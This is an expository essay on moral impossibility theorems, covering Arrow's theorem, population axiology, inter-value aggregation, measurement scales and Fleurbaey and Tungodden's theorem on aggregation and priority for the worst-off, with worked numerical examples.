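# Moral impossibility theorems and whether value-function design can resolve conflicts between ethical principles

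## Value functions, ethical conditions and impossibility proofs

A moral impossibility theorem proves that no ranking of outcomes from better to worse can meet every requirement on a short list, even though each requirement looks reasonable on its own. The economist Kenneth Arrow published the best-known one in 1951, about procedures that turn many people's preferences into a single ranking. Philosophers have since proved others in population axiology, the study of how to rank possible populations that may differ in size and in how well their members live. All existing theories in that field face serious objections. Greaves argues in *Population axiology* that the theorems show this is no coincidence, and that choosing a theory appears to mean choosing which intuition one is least unwilling to give up.

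The theorems matter in practice because public bodies already rank outcomes by formula. Britain's National Health Service uses the quality-adjusted life year, a measure that weights each year of life by its quality. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, points out that the theorems apply to such measures and to any system that implements them.

### Outcomes, rankings and numbers

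An outcome is one way things could turn out. Suppose Ana and Ben promised their dying father they would keep his orchard. They can keep it (outcome x), sell it and put nearly all the money into Ana's business (outcome y), or sell it and share the money equally (outcome z).

A welfare level measures how good a life is for the person who lives it. Lives with positive levels are worth living, and lives with negative levels are not. If the siblings keep the orchard, each has a welfare level of 6.

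| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Total welfare | Gap | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x: keep the orchard | 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 | kept |
| y: sell, money to Ana | 10 | 5 | 15 | 5 | broken |
| z: sell, equal shares | 7 | 7 | 14 | 0 | broken |

The last three columns list attributes, which are features of an option that can count for or against it. Total welfare and a broken promise are both attributes.

A betterness ordering ranks outcomes by the relation "at least as good as". It is transitive: if z is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as x, then z is at least as good as x. Unless a writer says otherwise, it is also complete, meaning that of any two outcomes, one is at least as good as the other. Someone who thinks that keeping a promise and making money cannot be compared has an incomplete ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) calls a ranking with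 both properties a weak ordering, "weak" because it allows ties. Some theorists, such as Adler (2016) in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, work with quasiorderings, which are transitive but may leave some pairs unranked.

A value function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Total welfare is a value function, and it ranks y (15) above z (14) and z above x (12). Any value function produces a complete and transitive ordering of outcomes, because the real numbers are ordered that way. But some complete and transitive orderings over infinitely many outcomes cannot be represented by a real-valued function, including certain rankings that place one good above any amount of another.

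A condition is a requirement, backed by an ethical judgement, that a ranking has to meet. Economists constantly use weak Pareto, which, as Adler states it, requires the collective ranking to place one alternative strictly above another if everyone in the community strictly prefers it. Strong Pareto requires the same ranking if at least one person strictly prefers the alternative and everyone else likes it at least as much as the other. A ranking can therefore meet the weak condition and fail the strong one. An impossibility proof that assumes only weak conditions rules out more rankings and is harder to dismiss.

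Many conditions also include the clause "other things being equal". Suppose that, under one such condition, an outcome is better than another if everyone has a higher welfare level in it, other things being equal. Both siblings have a higher welfare level in z than in x, but the condition does not apply to these two outcomes because the siblings have broken a promise only in z.

Writers often call such conditions axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the word can mislead, since Arrow's conditions are not almost impossible to doubt, as truths of logic or geometry are. Arrow himself called them "value judgments". Adler similarly says that the mathematics of social choice can show which conditions no ranking can meet together, but that the reasons for wanting them come from ethics, political theory or metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about.

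### Combining people and combining values

Aggregation means making one verdict out of several inputs, and the theorems concern two kinds of it that are easy to run together.

One kind of aggregation combines the interests of many people. It takes how each person fares, or what each prefers, and produces a ranking for the group. In the orchard case, adding 10 and 5 to get a total of 15 is aggregation of this kind, and the hard question is how much Ana must gain to make up for a loss to Ben.

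The other kind combines moral principles or values, such as welfare, equality, privacy or keeping one's word, each of which may favour a different option. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, call the two kinds interpersonal and inter-value aggregation. They illustrate the second with an automated moderator that must decide whether to remove a post containing "Napalm Girl", the war photograph of a naked child. Removal rates favourably for protecting children, neutrally on public-domain status and unfavourably for suppressing a historical document. Leaving the post up rates unfavourably on the first factor and favourably on the other two.

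The verdict depends on how those marks are combined. If the moderator counts favourable marks, leaving the post up wins by two to one. Baum and Slavkovik also try a priority rule that gives each option the mark of its most decisive factor. If historical importance is most decisive for removal, and the child's nakedness for leaving the post up, both options come out unfavourable and the rule produces a tie. The two calculations use the same factual judgements and differ only in the rule for combining them, so the choice of rule is itself a moral choice.

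One might try to choose a rule for combining values by listing conditions it must meet. Baum and Slavkovik propose four: a single value comes back unchanged, adding a morally neutral value makes no difference, adding a positive value raises the result, and raising one value never lowers the result. Addition of real numbers meets all four, but averaging does not, because including a neutral value of 0 with 4 and 2 lowers the average from 3 to 2. Conditions can therefore help separate good rules from bad, and showing that a set of them is contradictory requires a proof.

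Both kinds of aggregation can arise in the same problem. In the orchard example, the siblings' interests compete with each other and also with a promise. Arrhenius (2000), in *An impossibility theorem for welfarist axiologies*, proves a theorem for rankings that count only welfare, then discusses how it might extend to pluralist rankings, which count other values too. Adler studies a mixed case, how to combine different people's moral rankings. This problem arises for metaethical theories on which moral facts consist in what a community of idealised advisers would prefer. The inputs are people's rankings, as in an election, but each adviser's ranking is already a verdict on how the values combine.

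### A contradiction in three steps

The simplest impossibility proof needs three outcomes and three conditions. For the orchard, take these:

- **Gain.** An outcome is better than another if its total welfare is at least 3 points higher and nobody loses more than 1 point.
- **Equality.** If two outcomes do not differ over the promise, an equal distribution is better than an unequal one, provided that its total is at most 1 point lower.
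- **Promise.** If welfare is equally distributed in both outcomes, keeping the promise is better than breaking it, unless breaking it raises total welfare by at least 3 points.

The conditions reflect the ordinary judgements that large benefits can justify small losses, that a fair division is worth a small sacrifice, and that a modest profit does not excuse breaking a promise. Moving from x to y raises total welfare from 12 to 15 and lowers Ben's by 1 point, so by Gain y is better than x. Moving from y to z lowers total welfare by 1 point but removes the inequality, so by Equality z is better than y. But z breaks a promise that x keeps and has only 2 more points of total welfare, so by Promise x is better than z.

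A value function V that met all three conditions would have to satisfy

V(x) < V(y) < V(z) < V(x).

It would follow that V(x) is smaller than itself, and no number is. The conditions cannot all hold.

A designer's natural reaction is to look for better weights. Suppose the value of an outcome is total welfare, minus *a* times the gap between the siblings, minus *b* if they break the promise. Then V(x) = 12, V(y) = 15 − 5*a* − *b* and V(z) = 14 − *b*. Equality requires 5*a* to be more than 1. Promise requires *b* to be more than 2. Together the two penalties on y must exceed 3, while Gain requires them to come to less than 3. Changing the weights only moves the failure around:

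| *a* | *b* | V(x) | V(y) | V(z) | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 12 | 12.5 | 13 | Promise |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 12 | 11 | 11.5 | Gain |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 12 | 12.3 | 11.8 | Equality |

The three-step argument applies to every value function, including those nobody has thought of, because it relies only on the fact that V assigns one number to each outcome. The table alone could not rule out that a function using squares, logarithms or thresholds might do better. Arrow's innovation was to apply this kind of general reasoning to voting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Marquis de Condorcet, Jean-Charles de Borda and their successors had studied particular voting methods and their faults, whereas Arrow began with the properties one might want and asked which methods have them.

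Eckersley observes that the difficulty persists in systems that learn an objective from human feedback, perhaps in the form of a neural network, whenever the network's output amounts to a complete ordering. Human supervisors contribute to the problem because their answers can reflect the same conflict when they compare outcomes two at a time. He makes the same point about mixtures of moral theories, such as an imagined parliament in which several theories vote. The mixture still needs an exchange rate between its parts, and the theorems still apply to it.

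The published proofs are longer, but many have the same structure. Eckersley describes Arrhenius's theorem as a cycle of states of the world, each of which some principle requires to be better than the next. Some steps in a cycle can require only "at least as good as", but at least one must require "better than", because otherwise a ranking could satisfy every condition by treating all the states as equally good. Arrow's proof is less direct, since it concerns procedures that must handle many different sets of preferences. All of these theorems differ from the orchard example in their conditions, and they have force to the extent that people would be reluctant to give those conditions up. The orchard's 3-point and 1-point thresholds are arbitrary, and most people would give one of them up without regret.

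### What can still change

If the proof is valid, any way out has to alter something that the proof took as given.

The obvious thing to give up is a condition. Without Promise, the options in the orchard example can be ranked z, then y, then x. In population axiology, some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any large population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living is better, and so they drop the condition that forbids it. But a weaker condition may be enough to restore the contradiction. *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics* (2011) replaces that condition with a logically weaker and more intuitive one and still derives an impossibility. Eckersley worries instead about who is entitled to make the choice. With so much uncertainty and so little political agreement, he thinks it would be irresponsible at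 present to build any of the unwelcome conclusions into a system that makes high-stakes decisions.

Another possibility is to use richer information about welfare. Arrow's procedures use only each person's ranking of the alternatives, not how strong the preferences are or how they compare between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats the remark that his theorem is about "trying to do too much with too little information". Richer information does offer ways to avoid his result, but it does not help in the orchard case, where the siblings' welfare levels are already numerical and comparable. How far better information helps depends on what the particular proof assumed about welfare, and Thomas (2018) argues that some of the population theorems rest on a background assumption about the structure of welfare that cannot be taken for granted.

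One can also weaken the ordering. Suppose Ana and Ben decide that selling the orchard is not comparable with keeping it, so that x has no rank relative to y or z, while z remains better than y. This removes the cycle but violates Gain and Promise, which each require a definite ranking. Giving up transitivity, and even acyclicity (the ban on chains of "better than" that return to their starting point), would satisfy all three conditions, but whichever outcome the siblings chose, another would be better. Milder proposals treat some comparisons as vague, as Thomas does, or replace the single ordering with probabilities over several, which is one of Eckersley's suggestions.

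The remaining approach is to let the assessment depend on context, meaning the situation in which someone assesses an option, including the other options available and the prevailing norms. The three-step proof assumed that V(x) is the same number in the comparison with y as in the comparison with z. If x can have a different value in each comparison, the inequalities no longer lead to a contradiction. In Baum and Slavkovik's model, the morally relevant factors are a function of both the option and the context. Their example is a hierarchy in which freedom of expression outweighs privacy only where there is an overriding public interest. A context-specific attribute function is a rule that sets, for each context, which attributes count, how far an option has them or how much they weigh. It gives a designer far more freedom than a fixed formula. But when Ana and Ben consider all three options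 together, there is only one context, and the original contradiction returns unless one of the conditions is given up in that context.

Each of these changes removes a formal contradiction, but that alone does not resolve the moral conflict. The conflict is resolved if there is good reason, apart from the wish to escape the theorem, to think that one of the requirements was mistaken or badly stated. Thomas, for example, argues that a supposedly egalitarian condition in some of the theorems fails to capture what egalitarians actually believe. Without such a reason, and if the judgement behind the abandoned requirement is as compelling as before, adopting the new value function only means choosing which principle to break. The value of this design work depends on whether any of the changes does more than that.

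## Arrow's theorem applied to people and to moral principles

The orchard proof concerned one ranking of three outcomes, whereas Arrow's theorem concerns procedures for producing rankings. Such a procedure takes a profile, which lists each person's ranking of the alternatives, and returns one ranking for the group. The most familiar example is majority voting on each pair of alternatives. Condorcet showed in 1785 that the majority's preferences can be cyclic even when each voter's ranking is transitive. Suppose one voter ranks three candidates A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

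Arrow showed that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. He laid down five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in their modern form:

- Unrestricted domain: the procedure works for every possible profile, however people rank the alternatives.
- Ordering: the group's ranking is always complete and transitive.
- Weak Pareto: the group's ranking follows any strict preference that everyone shares.
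- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if each person ranks x against y the same way in two profiles, the group's ranking of x and y is also the same in both.
- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose strict preferences the group's ranking follows in every profile.

If there are at least three alternatives and a finite number of people, no procedure meets all five conditions. Majority voting meets all of them except ordering. The Borda count, which awards points for each place in a voter's ranking, always produces an ordering but violates independence. Copying one person's ranking in every profile violates only non-dictatorship.

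### How the proof works

The economist Cato observes that most proofs of Arrow's theorem have the same two steps, both about decisive groups. A group is decisive over x against y if the procedure ranks x above y whenever every member strictly prefers x to y, whatever anyone else prefers.

The spreading step shows that a group with power over one pair has power over all pairs. Suppose the social ranking puts x above y whenever everyone in a group G prefers x to y and everyone else prefers y to x. For any third alternative z, there is a profile in which members of G rank x first, y second and z third, while everyone else ranks y above both x and z. The social ranking then puts x above y by assumption, and y above z by weak Pareto, because everyone prefers y to z. By transitivity, it puts x above z. The profile leaves open how people outside G rank x against z, and by independence, nobody's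 opinion of y can affect the social ranking of x and z. G is therefore decisive over x against z. Similar arguments extend its power to every other pair.

The shrinking step shows that any decisive group with more than one member contains a smaller decisive group. Split G into two parts and consider this profile:

| People | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part of G | x | y | z |
| The other part of G | y | z | x |
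| Everyone else | z | x | y |

All of G prefers y to z, so y is above z. The procedure must also rank x against y. If x is at least as high as y, then by transitivity x is above z, although only the part of G in the top row prefers x to z. If instead y is above x, only the part in the middle row prefers y to x. Either way, the ranking follows one part of G on a pair where everyone else has the opposite preference. By independence, it will follow that part whenever people's preferences over that pair are the same, and by the spreading step that part is decisive over every pair.

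By weak Pareto, the whole population is decisive. Splitting it repeatedly must end with a decisive group of one person, who is a dictator. The profile in the table has the same pattern as Condorcet's, so his cycle is central to the general proof.

### Principles in place of voters

Nothing in the proof depends on the rankings belonging to people. Suppose a town is choosing among three ways to run its schools. Policy a sorts children by examination, policy b gives every child the same schooling, and policy c leaves parents to choose or found schools as they like. The town cares about welfare, equality and liberty, and the policies rank as follows:

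| Principle | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | a | b | c |
| Equality | b | c | a |
| Liberty | c | a | b |

Suppose a town judges three policies by welfare, liberty and equality. Policy a is better than b for welfare and liberty, b is better than c for welfare and equality, and c is better than a for equality and liberty. If the town compares each pair of policies by the majority of its principles, its preferences form a cycle, even if its citizens agree on every fact and every principle. Kenneth May used the same idea in 1954 to explain experiments in which individual people's preferences were cyclic.

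Arrow's theorem extends the problem to every other way of combining the three rankings, provided that Arrow's conditions hold for principles. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) applies the framework to any concept with several underlying dimensions, including democracy, biodiversity and scientific confirmation. People who are unsure which moral theory is correct face a similar problem, with theories in place of voters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the political scientist William Riker took Arrow to have proved that populist democracy is impossible. When applied to principles, the theorem instead casts doubt on whether one policy can be better than another overall, rather than only in some respect.

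A principle would be a dictator if its strict ranking always settled the overall ranking, leaving the other principles to break ties at most. This is a form of lexical priority, in which any amount of one good outranks every amount of another. Some philosophers defend such priorities in particular fields. If welfare were the dictator in the town's case, no gain in equality or liberty could justify the slightest loss of welfare, so non-dictatorship looks reasonable here.

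### Which conditions carry over

Weak Pareto is easier to defend for principles than for people. Applied to people, it considers only their preferences, and the economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that, given unrestricted domain, it conflicts with guaranteeing each person a private sphere where their own preference prevails. The town can avoid this objection by including liberty in its list of principles. If the list is complete and one policy is better by every principle on it, nothing remains that could make that policy worse. Some attributes have an ideal amount, beyond which more is worse. For these, Hedden and Nebel suggest that the relevant attribute is closeness to the ideal amount.

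The case for the ordering condition is also stronger here. The economist James Buchanan objected that Arrow had demanded from a group the kind of rationality that belongs to a person, but this objection loses much of its force when a single deliberator is trying to work out which policy is better. Arrow later defended transitivity on the grounds that a choice should not depend on the path people take to it. In the school cycle, the result depends on which comparisons the town makes first. If it compares a with b and b with c, and then compares the two winners, it ends with a. Starting with a against c and b against c instead leads to b.

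Piggins (2017), in *Sen's proofs of the Arrow and Gibbard theorems*, points out that the proof's spreading step needs only "better than" to be transitive, while the shrinking step needs "at least as good as" to be transitive. Allan Gibbard proved that keeping only the weaker requirement, so that ties need not carry over from pair to pair, allows only oligarchies. In an oligarchy, a fixed group prevails when its members agree, and each member can veto a ranking that goes against their strict preference. If welfare, equality and liberty all have a veto, every pair of school policies ties, because every possible verdict goes against at least one of them. This avoids the cycle but doesn't help the town choose a policy.

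Unrestricted domain is harder to transfer. Arrow wanted a procedure that people could adopt before learning anyone's tastes. Even for people, this can be more than they need. If everyone sharing a pie is selfish, the procedure doesn't have to handle profiles in which some want a smaller slice. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting by an odd number of people never cycles if each has a favourite point on a common scale, such as left to right, and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. Under this assumption, if one option lies between two others on the scale, nobody ranks it worst of the three. Each of the school policies is worst by some principle, so Black's result does not help the town.

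The philosopher Susan Hurley raised a more basic objection in 1985. A person's preference between a and b can change while a and b stay the same, but a moral criterion's ranking of them cannot. For b to rank last for equality instead of first, either the policies or the meaning of equality would have to be different. A procedure that covers every profile therefore has to combine principles in cases that could never arise.

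Hedden and Nebel reply that the town may not know which policy produces most equality, and may want a method that works whatever it discovers. A policy described only in outline could also turn out to have different effects. Their most important reply is that impossibility results hold even with a single profile. Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, published such results in 1976. Their proofs replace independence with neutrality, which requires the overall verdict on x and y to match the verdict on z and w if people's preferences between x and y follow the same pattern as their preferences between z and w. A sufficiently varied set of alternatives can then replace the variety of profiles in Arrow's proof.

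Neutrality is hard to accept if the inputs are people's preferences. Paul favours and Peter opposes a transfer from Peter to Paul, whether Peter is rich and Paul poor or the reverse, so neutrality requires treating the two transfers alike. Neutrality makes more sense if the inputs are principles, because the two transfers differ in their effect on equality.

Hurley rejects neutrality for principles as well. In her illustration, the best state of affairs is the one with the most welfare, unless pursuing it would leave someone below a minimum level of resources, in which case equality takes priority. The weight of each principle therefore depends on the circumstances. Hedden and Nebel reply that the number of people below the minimum may be a further attribute, so the weights need not change. They concede that new attributes may not vary independently of the old ones, as the single-profile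 proofs require. For instance, if each person's welfare is one attribute and equality of welfare is another, nobody can change one person's welfare while keeping all the other attributes fixed. Hurley's objection therefore does not remove the problem in general, though the single-profile results fail to establish it for every list of principles.

Vannucci (2022), in *Agenda Manipulation-Proofness, Stalemates, and Redundant Elicitation in Preference Aggregation*, interprets Arrow's main argument for independence as a concern about agenda manipulation, in which someone influences the decision by controlling the list of options. Other theorists worry about dishonest voting. Under the Borda count, for example, voters can help their favourite by ranking its closest rival last. Dishonest voting is not a concern when moral principles take the place of voters, but the concern about agenda manipulation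 partly remains because someone still chooses which policies to compare.

A better argument for independence in the moral case concerns evidence. Suppose the town uses a Borda count, with three points for first place, two for second and one for third, and all three school policies score 6. Then new research shows that c is better for welfare than b, though still worse than a. The scores become 6 for a, 5 for b and 7 for c, so a now ranks above b, although the town has learned nothing new about either. Independence rules this out, and rightly so if the new research has no bearing on how a and b compare.

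The opposing argument is that a ranking does not directly show the size of the gaps between policies. When c falls between a and b in the welfare ranking, the Borda count treats the gap between a and b as larger. This is a poor measure of the gap, because the number of policies in between depends on which policies someone has thought of. If the size of the gaps matters, the town would do better to measure them.

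### Sen's escape and its price

In 1970 Sen extended Arrow's framework by replacing rankings with numerical scores, which can represent how much better one alternative is than another. He found that the impossibility remains if one person's scores cannot be compared with another's. If they can be compared, a procedure can add them up, with weights if desired, and rank the alternatives in every case.

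For the town, the comparison has to hold between principles. Leaving liberty aside for now, suppose policy a scores 10 for welfare and 2 for equality, while policy b scores 6 for welfare and 5 for equality.

| Method | a | b | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 10 + 2 = 12 | 6 + 5 = 11 | a |
| Double the equality scores, then add | 10 + 4 = 14 | 6 + 10 = 16 | b |
| Multiply the scores | 10 × 2 = 20 | 6 × 5 = 30 | b |
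| Double the equality scores, then multiply | 10 × 4 = 40 | 6 × 10 = 60 | b |
| Add 10 to the equality scores, then multiply | 10 × 12 = 120 | 6 × 15 = 90 | a |

Doubling the equality scores may only change the unit, like measuring length in half-metres instead of metres. Yet it reverses which policy has the higher total. Policy a has 4 more units of welfare and b has 3 more units of equality, so if a unit of welfare has weight *w* and a unit of equality has weight *e*, a is better exactly when 4*w* is more than 3*e*. The ratio between *w* and *e* cannot be found by arithmetic. That ratio expresses how much welfare the town should give up for a certain amount of equality, which is the moral question the town began with.

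Multiplying the scores ranks b above a in either unit, but the ranking depends on where each scale has its zero. Moving the zero of the equality scale by 10 makes a the better policy. Multiplication can also rank outcomes wrongly when scores are negative. An outcome scoring −2 and −3 has a product of 6, while one scoring −1 and −1 has a product of 1, although the second outcome is better on both attributes.

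Grades are a less demanding alternative to numerical scores. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki showed in 2007 that letting people grade alternatives, for example as good, acceptable or poor, can avoid Arrow's result. Ranking the alternatives by their median grade meets graded versions of all Arrow's conditions when the number of people is odd and at least three. But everyone has to use the same standard for each grade. If their standards may differ widely, the grades contain no more information than rankings, and a closely related impossibility result applies. To use this method, the town would need to know what level of liberty is as good, for liberty, as a "good" level of equality is for equality.

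### Attributes on different types of scale

The standard theory of measurement distinguishes scales by the changes one can make to the numbers without losing information:

| Scale | What the numbers show | Permissible changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | order only | any change that preserves order | a ranking by beauty |
| Interval | order and relative size of differences | a new unit and a new zero | Celsius temperature |
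| Ratio | order, differences and ratios | a new unit only | mass |

Different people's welfare can presumably be measured on the same type of scale. Hedden and Nebel point out that we have no reason to expect this of different attributes. Perhaps pleasure has a ratio scale, the satisfaction of preferences an interval scale, and the contemplation of beauty only an ordinal one. A designer could treat them all as merely ordinal, but that discards information and brings back Arrow's problem. Converting the rankings into points would introduce the arbitrariness of the Borda count.

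Anna Khmelnitskaya proved that the difficulty remains even when some attributes are comparable. Her theorem divides the attributes into at least two groups, each with one type of scale. Attributes in the same group may be comparable, but attributes in different groups are not. The theorem keeps unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and a version of independence for numerical scores, and adds three further conditions. Options with identical scores must be equally good. Continuity requires that sufficiently small changes in the scores never overturn a strict ranking. Invariance requires that the overall ranking stay the same under any permissible change to the numbers in any group. If all these conditions hold, one group of attributes alone determines the entire ranking, including its ties.

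Two attributes are enough to show why. Suppose one option scores (0, 0) and others, such as (1, −1), have a positive score on the first attribute and a negative score on the second. All three types of scale permit multiplying either attribute's scores by a positive number. This leaves (0, 0) unchanged and can turn any of the other options into any other, so by invariance they must all compare with (0, 0) in the same way. They cannot all tie with it, because (2, −½) is better than (1, −1) by weak Pareto. If they are all better than (0, 0), then starting from (0, 0), the smallest gain on the first attribute outweighs any loss on the second. If they are all worse, then from the same starting point, the smallest loss on the second attribute outweighs any gain on the first.

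Continuity then prevents the second attribute from even breaking ties. Suppose the first attribute dominates. An option scoring (*s*, −1) is better than (0, 0) for every positive *s*, however small, so by continuity (0, −1) cannot be worse than (0, 0). A loss on the second attribute therefore has no effect on the ranking. A designer who gave up continuity could let the second attribute break ties, but tiny gains on the first would still outweigh huge losses on the second, which Hedden and Nebel think is too extreme for many concepts. The argument requires both positive and negative scores, which is why multiplication can work for two ratio-scale attributes that are always positive.

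### Hedden and Nebel's reply

Hedden and Nebel's main reply challenges invariance, which is usually accepted because a ranking should not depend on whether someone weighs things in pounds or kilograms. But scores can double either because the unit changed or because the policies did. If the town halves its unit of equality, the equality scores of a and b become 4 and 10, though the policies are the same. The town should then halve the weight of each unit, which keeps a ahead by 12 to 11. Suppose instead that the unit stays the same, and the scores become 4 and 10 because the town revises both policies to produce twice as much equality. Now the weight should stay the same, and b moves ahead by 16 to 14. Khmelnitskaya's framework contains only the numbers, so it cannot distinguish a new unit from a real change. Invariance therefore prevents the ranking from responding to some real changes as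 well as to changes of unit.

To separate changes of scale from real changes, Hedden and Nebel replace the numbers with the degrees they represent, such as a mass of 5 kilograms instead of the number 5. The theorem still holds, but invariance now plainly concerns real changes. One could still defend it, perhaps by arguing that nobody could detect the changes or that they are not genuine differences. Both claims are much more contentious than the point about pounds and kilograms. Without invariance, some rules meet all the other conditions. Hedden and Nebel describe one that chooses a reference amount for each ratio-scale attribute, a reference difference for each interval-scale attribute and a set of numbers for each ordinal attribute, and then adds up the results. They don't recommend this rule and use it only to show that such rules exist. They believe the same reply answers Arrow's theorem.

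The reply succeeds against the claim that overall comparisons across different types of scale are impossible. That claim depends on invariance, but the uncontroversial argument for invariance, which is about units, supports only a weaker requirement. A value function can meet this requirement by attaching its weights to real amounts, so that the weights adjust whenever the units change.

The choice of weights remains undecided, and the problem is sharpest for ordinal attributes. Take the revised policies, with b ahead of a by 16 to 14, and add liberty back as an ordinal attribute on which a ranks above b. If the designer gives a one extra point for liberty, b still wins, by 16 to 15. With three extra points, a wins by 17 to 16. Both sets of numbers respect the liberty ranking, which gives no reason to prefer either. Hedden and Nebel find it nonsensical to compare how free a country's elections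 are with how well it protects civil liberties. They can consistently still allow trade-offs, because judging that a gain in one makes up for a loss in the other does not involve comparing their levels. But every rule of the kind they describe contains such judgements, and measurement theory gives no reason to prefer one set of them to another. Hedden and Nebel expect the reasons to differ from concept to concept, and they allow that for some concepts there may be no fact about which rule is correct.

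## Small gains to many against large losses to few

Comparable measures of welfare remove Arrow's obstacle to adding up people's interests, but they leave open whether adding is always right. The conflict arises even when welfare is the only attribute we consider and we ignore promises, liberty and everything else. With a fixed population and exact knowledge of everyone's welfare level, we still have to decide when gains to some people make up for losses to others.

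The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a man called Jones, trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room and suffering extremely painful electric shocks. Freeing him means interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should free Jones at once, whether one million or a hundred million people are watching. Sakamoto (2023), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, applies the same judgement to expensive drugs for rare diseases, where a small cost to everyone can greatly improve a few patients' lives.

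Most people also accept that it would be wrong to cripple a million people to give Jones a slightly better bandage. Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010) name the two errors in the title of their paper, *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*. The tyranny of aggregation is sacrificing the worst-off to give tiny gains to enough well-off people. The tyranny of non-aggregation is imposing large losses on everyone else to give the worst-off a tiny gain.

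Giving extra weight to the worse off does not prevent the tyranny of aggregation. If the value of an outcome is the sum of the square roots of people's welfare levels, a unit of welfare counts for more the less a person has. When one person falls from 1 to 0, the sum drops by 1. When someone at 100 gains 0.01, it rises by about 0.0005, so 2,001 such gains outweigh the fall. Adding up plain welfare would require only 101 of them. Logarithms give the worst-off even more weight, but about 69,000 of the same gains would still outweigh a fall from 1 to 0.001. The same is true of any fixed function of this kind, because enough small gains of equal value will add up to more than any finite loss.

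Maximin and leximin produce the tyranny of non-aggregation just as easily. Maximin ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person alone. Leximin does the same, but breaks ties by the welfare of the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. Under either rule, a gain of 0.001 to the worst-off person outweighs any loss to the others that leaves them better off than that person.

### The theorem

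Fleurbaey and Tungodden's theorem uses very weak versions of both judgements, together with three standard conditions:

- Minimal non-aggregation: there are a poverty level, a higher affluence level, and a gain larger than a certain loss, such that the following always holds. If a worst-off person receives at least that gain and stays at or below the poverty level, while the best-off people each lose no more than that loss and remain best off and above the affluence level, the result is at least as good as before, however many best-off people there are.
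- Minimal aggregation: for at least one population size, whatever the starting distribution, some loss is small enough and some larger gain is large enough that imposing the loss on one person and giving the gain to everyone else makes things at least as good.
- Replication invariance: if we replace each person in two outcomes with the same number of people at that person's welfare level, the two outcomes compare as they did before.
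- Weak Pareto: if everyone has a higher welfare level in one outcome than in another, it is better.
- Pigou-Dalton transfer: moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one does not make things worse, provided that the giver does not end up below the receiver.

No quasi-ordering meets all five conditions, so allowing some pairs of outcomes to remain unranked does not help.

To illustrate the proof, let the poverty level be 10 and the affluence level 80, and suppose non-aggregation favours a gain of 6 to a worst-off person over a loss of 1 to each of the best-off. In outcome X, one person has 3 and four people have 100 each. In outcome Y, that person has 0 and the other four have 200 each. If a loss of 3 is small enough, and a gain of 100 each large enough, for minimal aggregation to apply, then Y is at least as good as X.

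If we make 303 copies of each outcome, each enlarged outcome has 303 poor people and 1,212 rich ones. By replication invariance, the enlarged Y is at least as good as the enlarged X. Starting from the enlarged Y, we take 1 from every rich person and give 6 to one poor person. By non-aggregation, the result is at least as good. We then share the 6 equally among all the poor, which by Pigou-Dalton makes the outcome no worse. We carry out these two steps 101 times.

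| Outcome | Each of 303 poor people | Each of 1,212 rich people |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged Y | 0 | 200 |
| After 1 round | 0.02 | 199 |
| After 50 rounds | 0.99 | 150 |
| After 101 rounds | 2 | 99 |
| Enlarged X | 3 | 100 |

By transitivity, the outcome after 101 rounds is at least as good as the enlarged Y. But everyone is better off in the enlarged X than after 101 rounds, so by weak Pareto the enlarged X is better than that outcome. The enlarged X is therefore better than the enlarged Y, which contradicts the earlier verdict. With other thresholds, the number of copies and rounds changes, but the proof is otherwise the same.

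The contradiction depends on replication invariance because the original group has only one poor person. A gain of 6 takes that person from 0 to 6, and another would take them past the poverty level. Non-aggregation therefore supports only one round, after which the rich still have 199. In the enlarged group, each gain of 6 is shared among so many people that 101 rounds leave the poor with only 2 each, while every round takes a full unit from every rich person. Replication invariance then implies that the verdict on the 1,515 people also holds for the original five.

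*On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off* (Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, 2009) gives a version that does not need weak Pareto or Pigou-Dalton. It assumes that any gain to a worst-off person, however small, outweighs some sufficiently small loss to each of the best-off. If a gain of 3 is enough to justify a loss of 1, only 100 copies are needed. The 100 poor people rise from 0 to 3 one at a time, and each of the 400 rich people loses 1 each time, falling from 200 to 100 in total. Since every step is a strict improvement, acyclicity can replace transitivity. The aggregation condition also need not apply to small populations, and the priority condition can be limited to conflicts between people in abject poverty and the extremely affluent.

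Asking which options are permissible instead of which are better does not help either. If all 101 outcomes in that sequence are available, priority for the worst-off rules out each of the first 100 because the next one is available. Aggregation and replication invariance rule out the last because the first is available, so no outcome is permissible.

### Why the worst-off gain absolute priority

Someone might respond by giving up minimal aggregation and keeping the protection for people like Jones. Fleurbaey and Tungodden show that this protection, though modest on its own, implies maximin when combined with replication invariance.

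This follows from the same rounds. Suppose that in one outcome the poor person has 0.001 and the four others have 100 each, while in another the poor person has 0 and the others have a million each. Make six billion copies of both. In the enlarged second outcome, 999,901 rounds bring the rich down to 99 and the poor up to slightly less than 0.001 each. Everyone is better off than this in the enlarged first outcome, so the first outcome must also be better for the original five people. A gain of 0.001 to one person has outweighed a loss of 999,900 to each of four others, although each use of non-aggregation gave a poor person 6 and took only 1 from each rich person.

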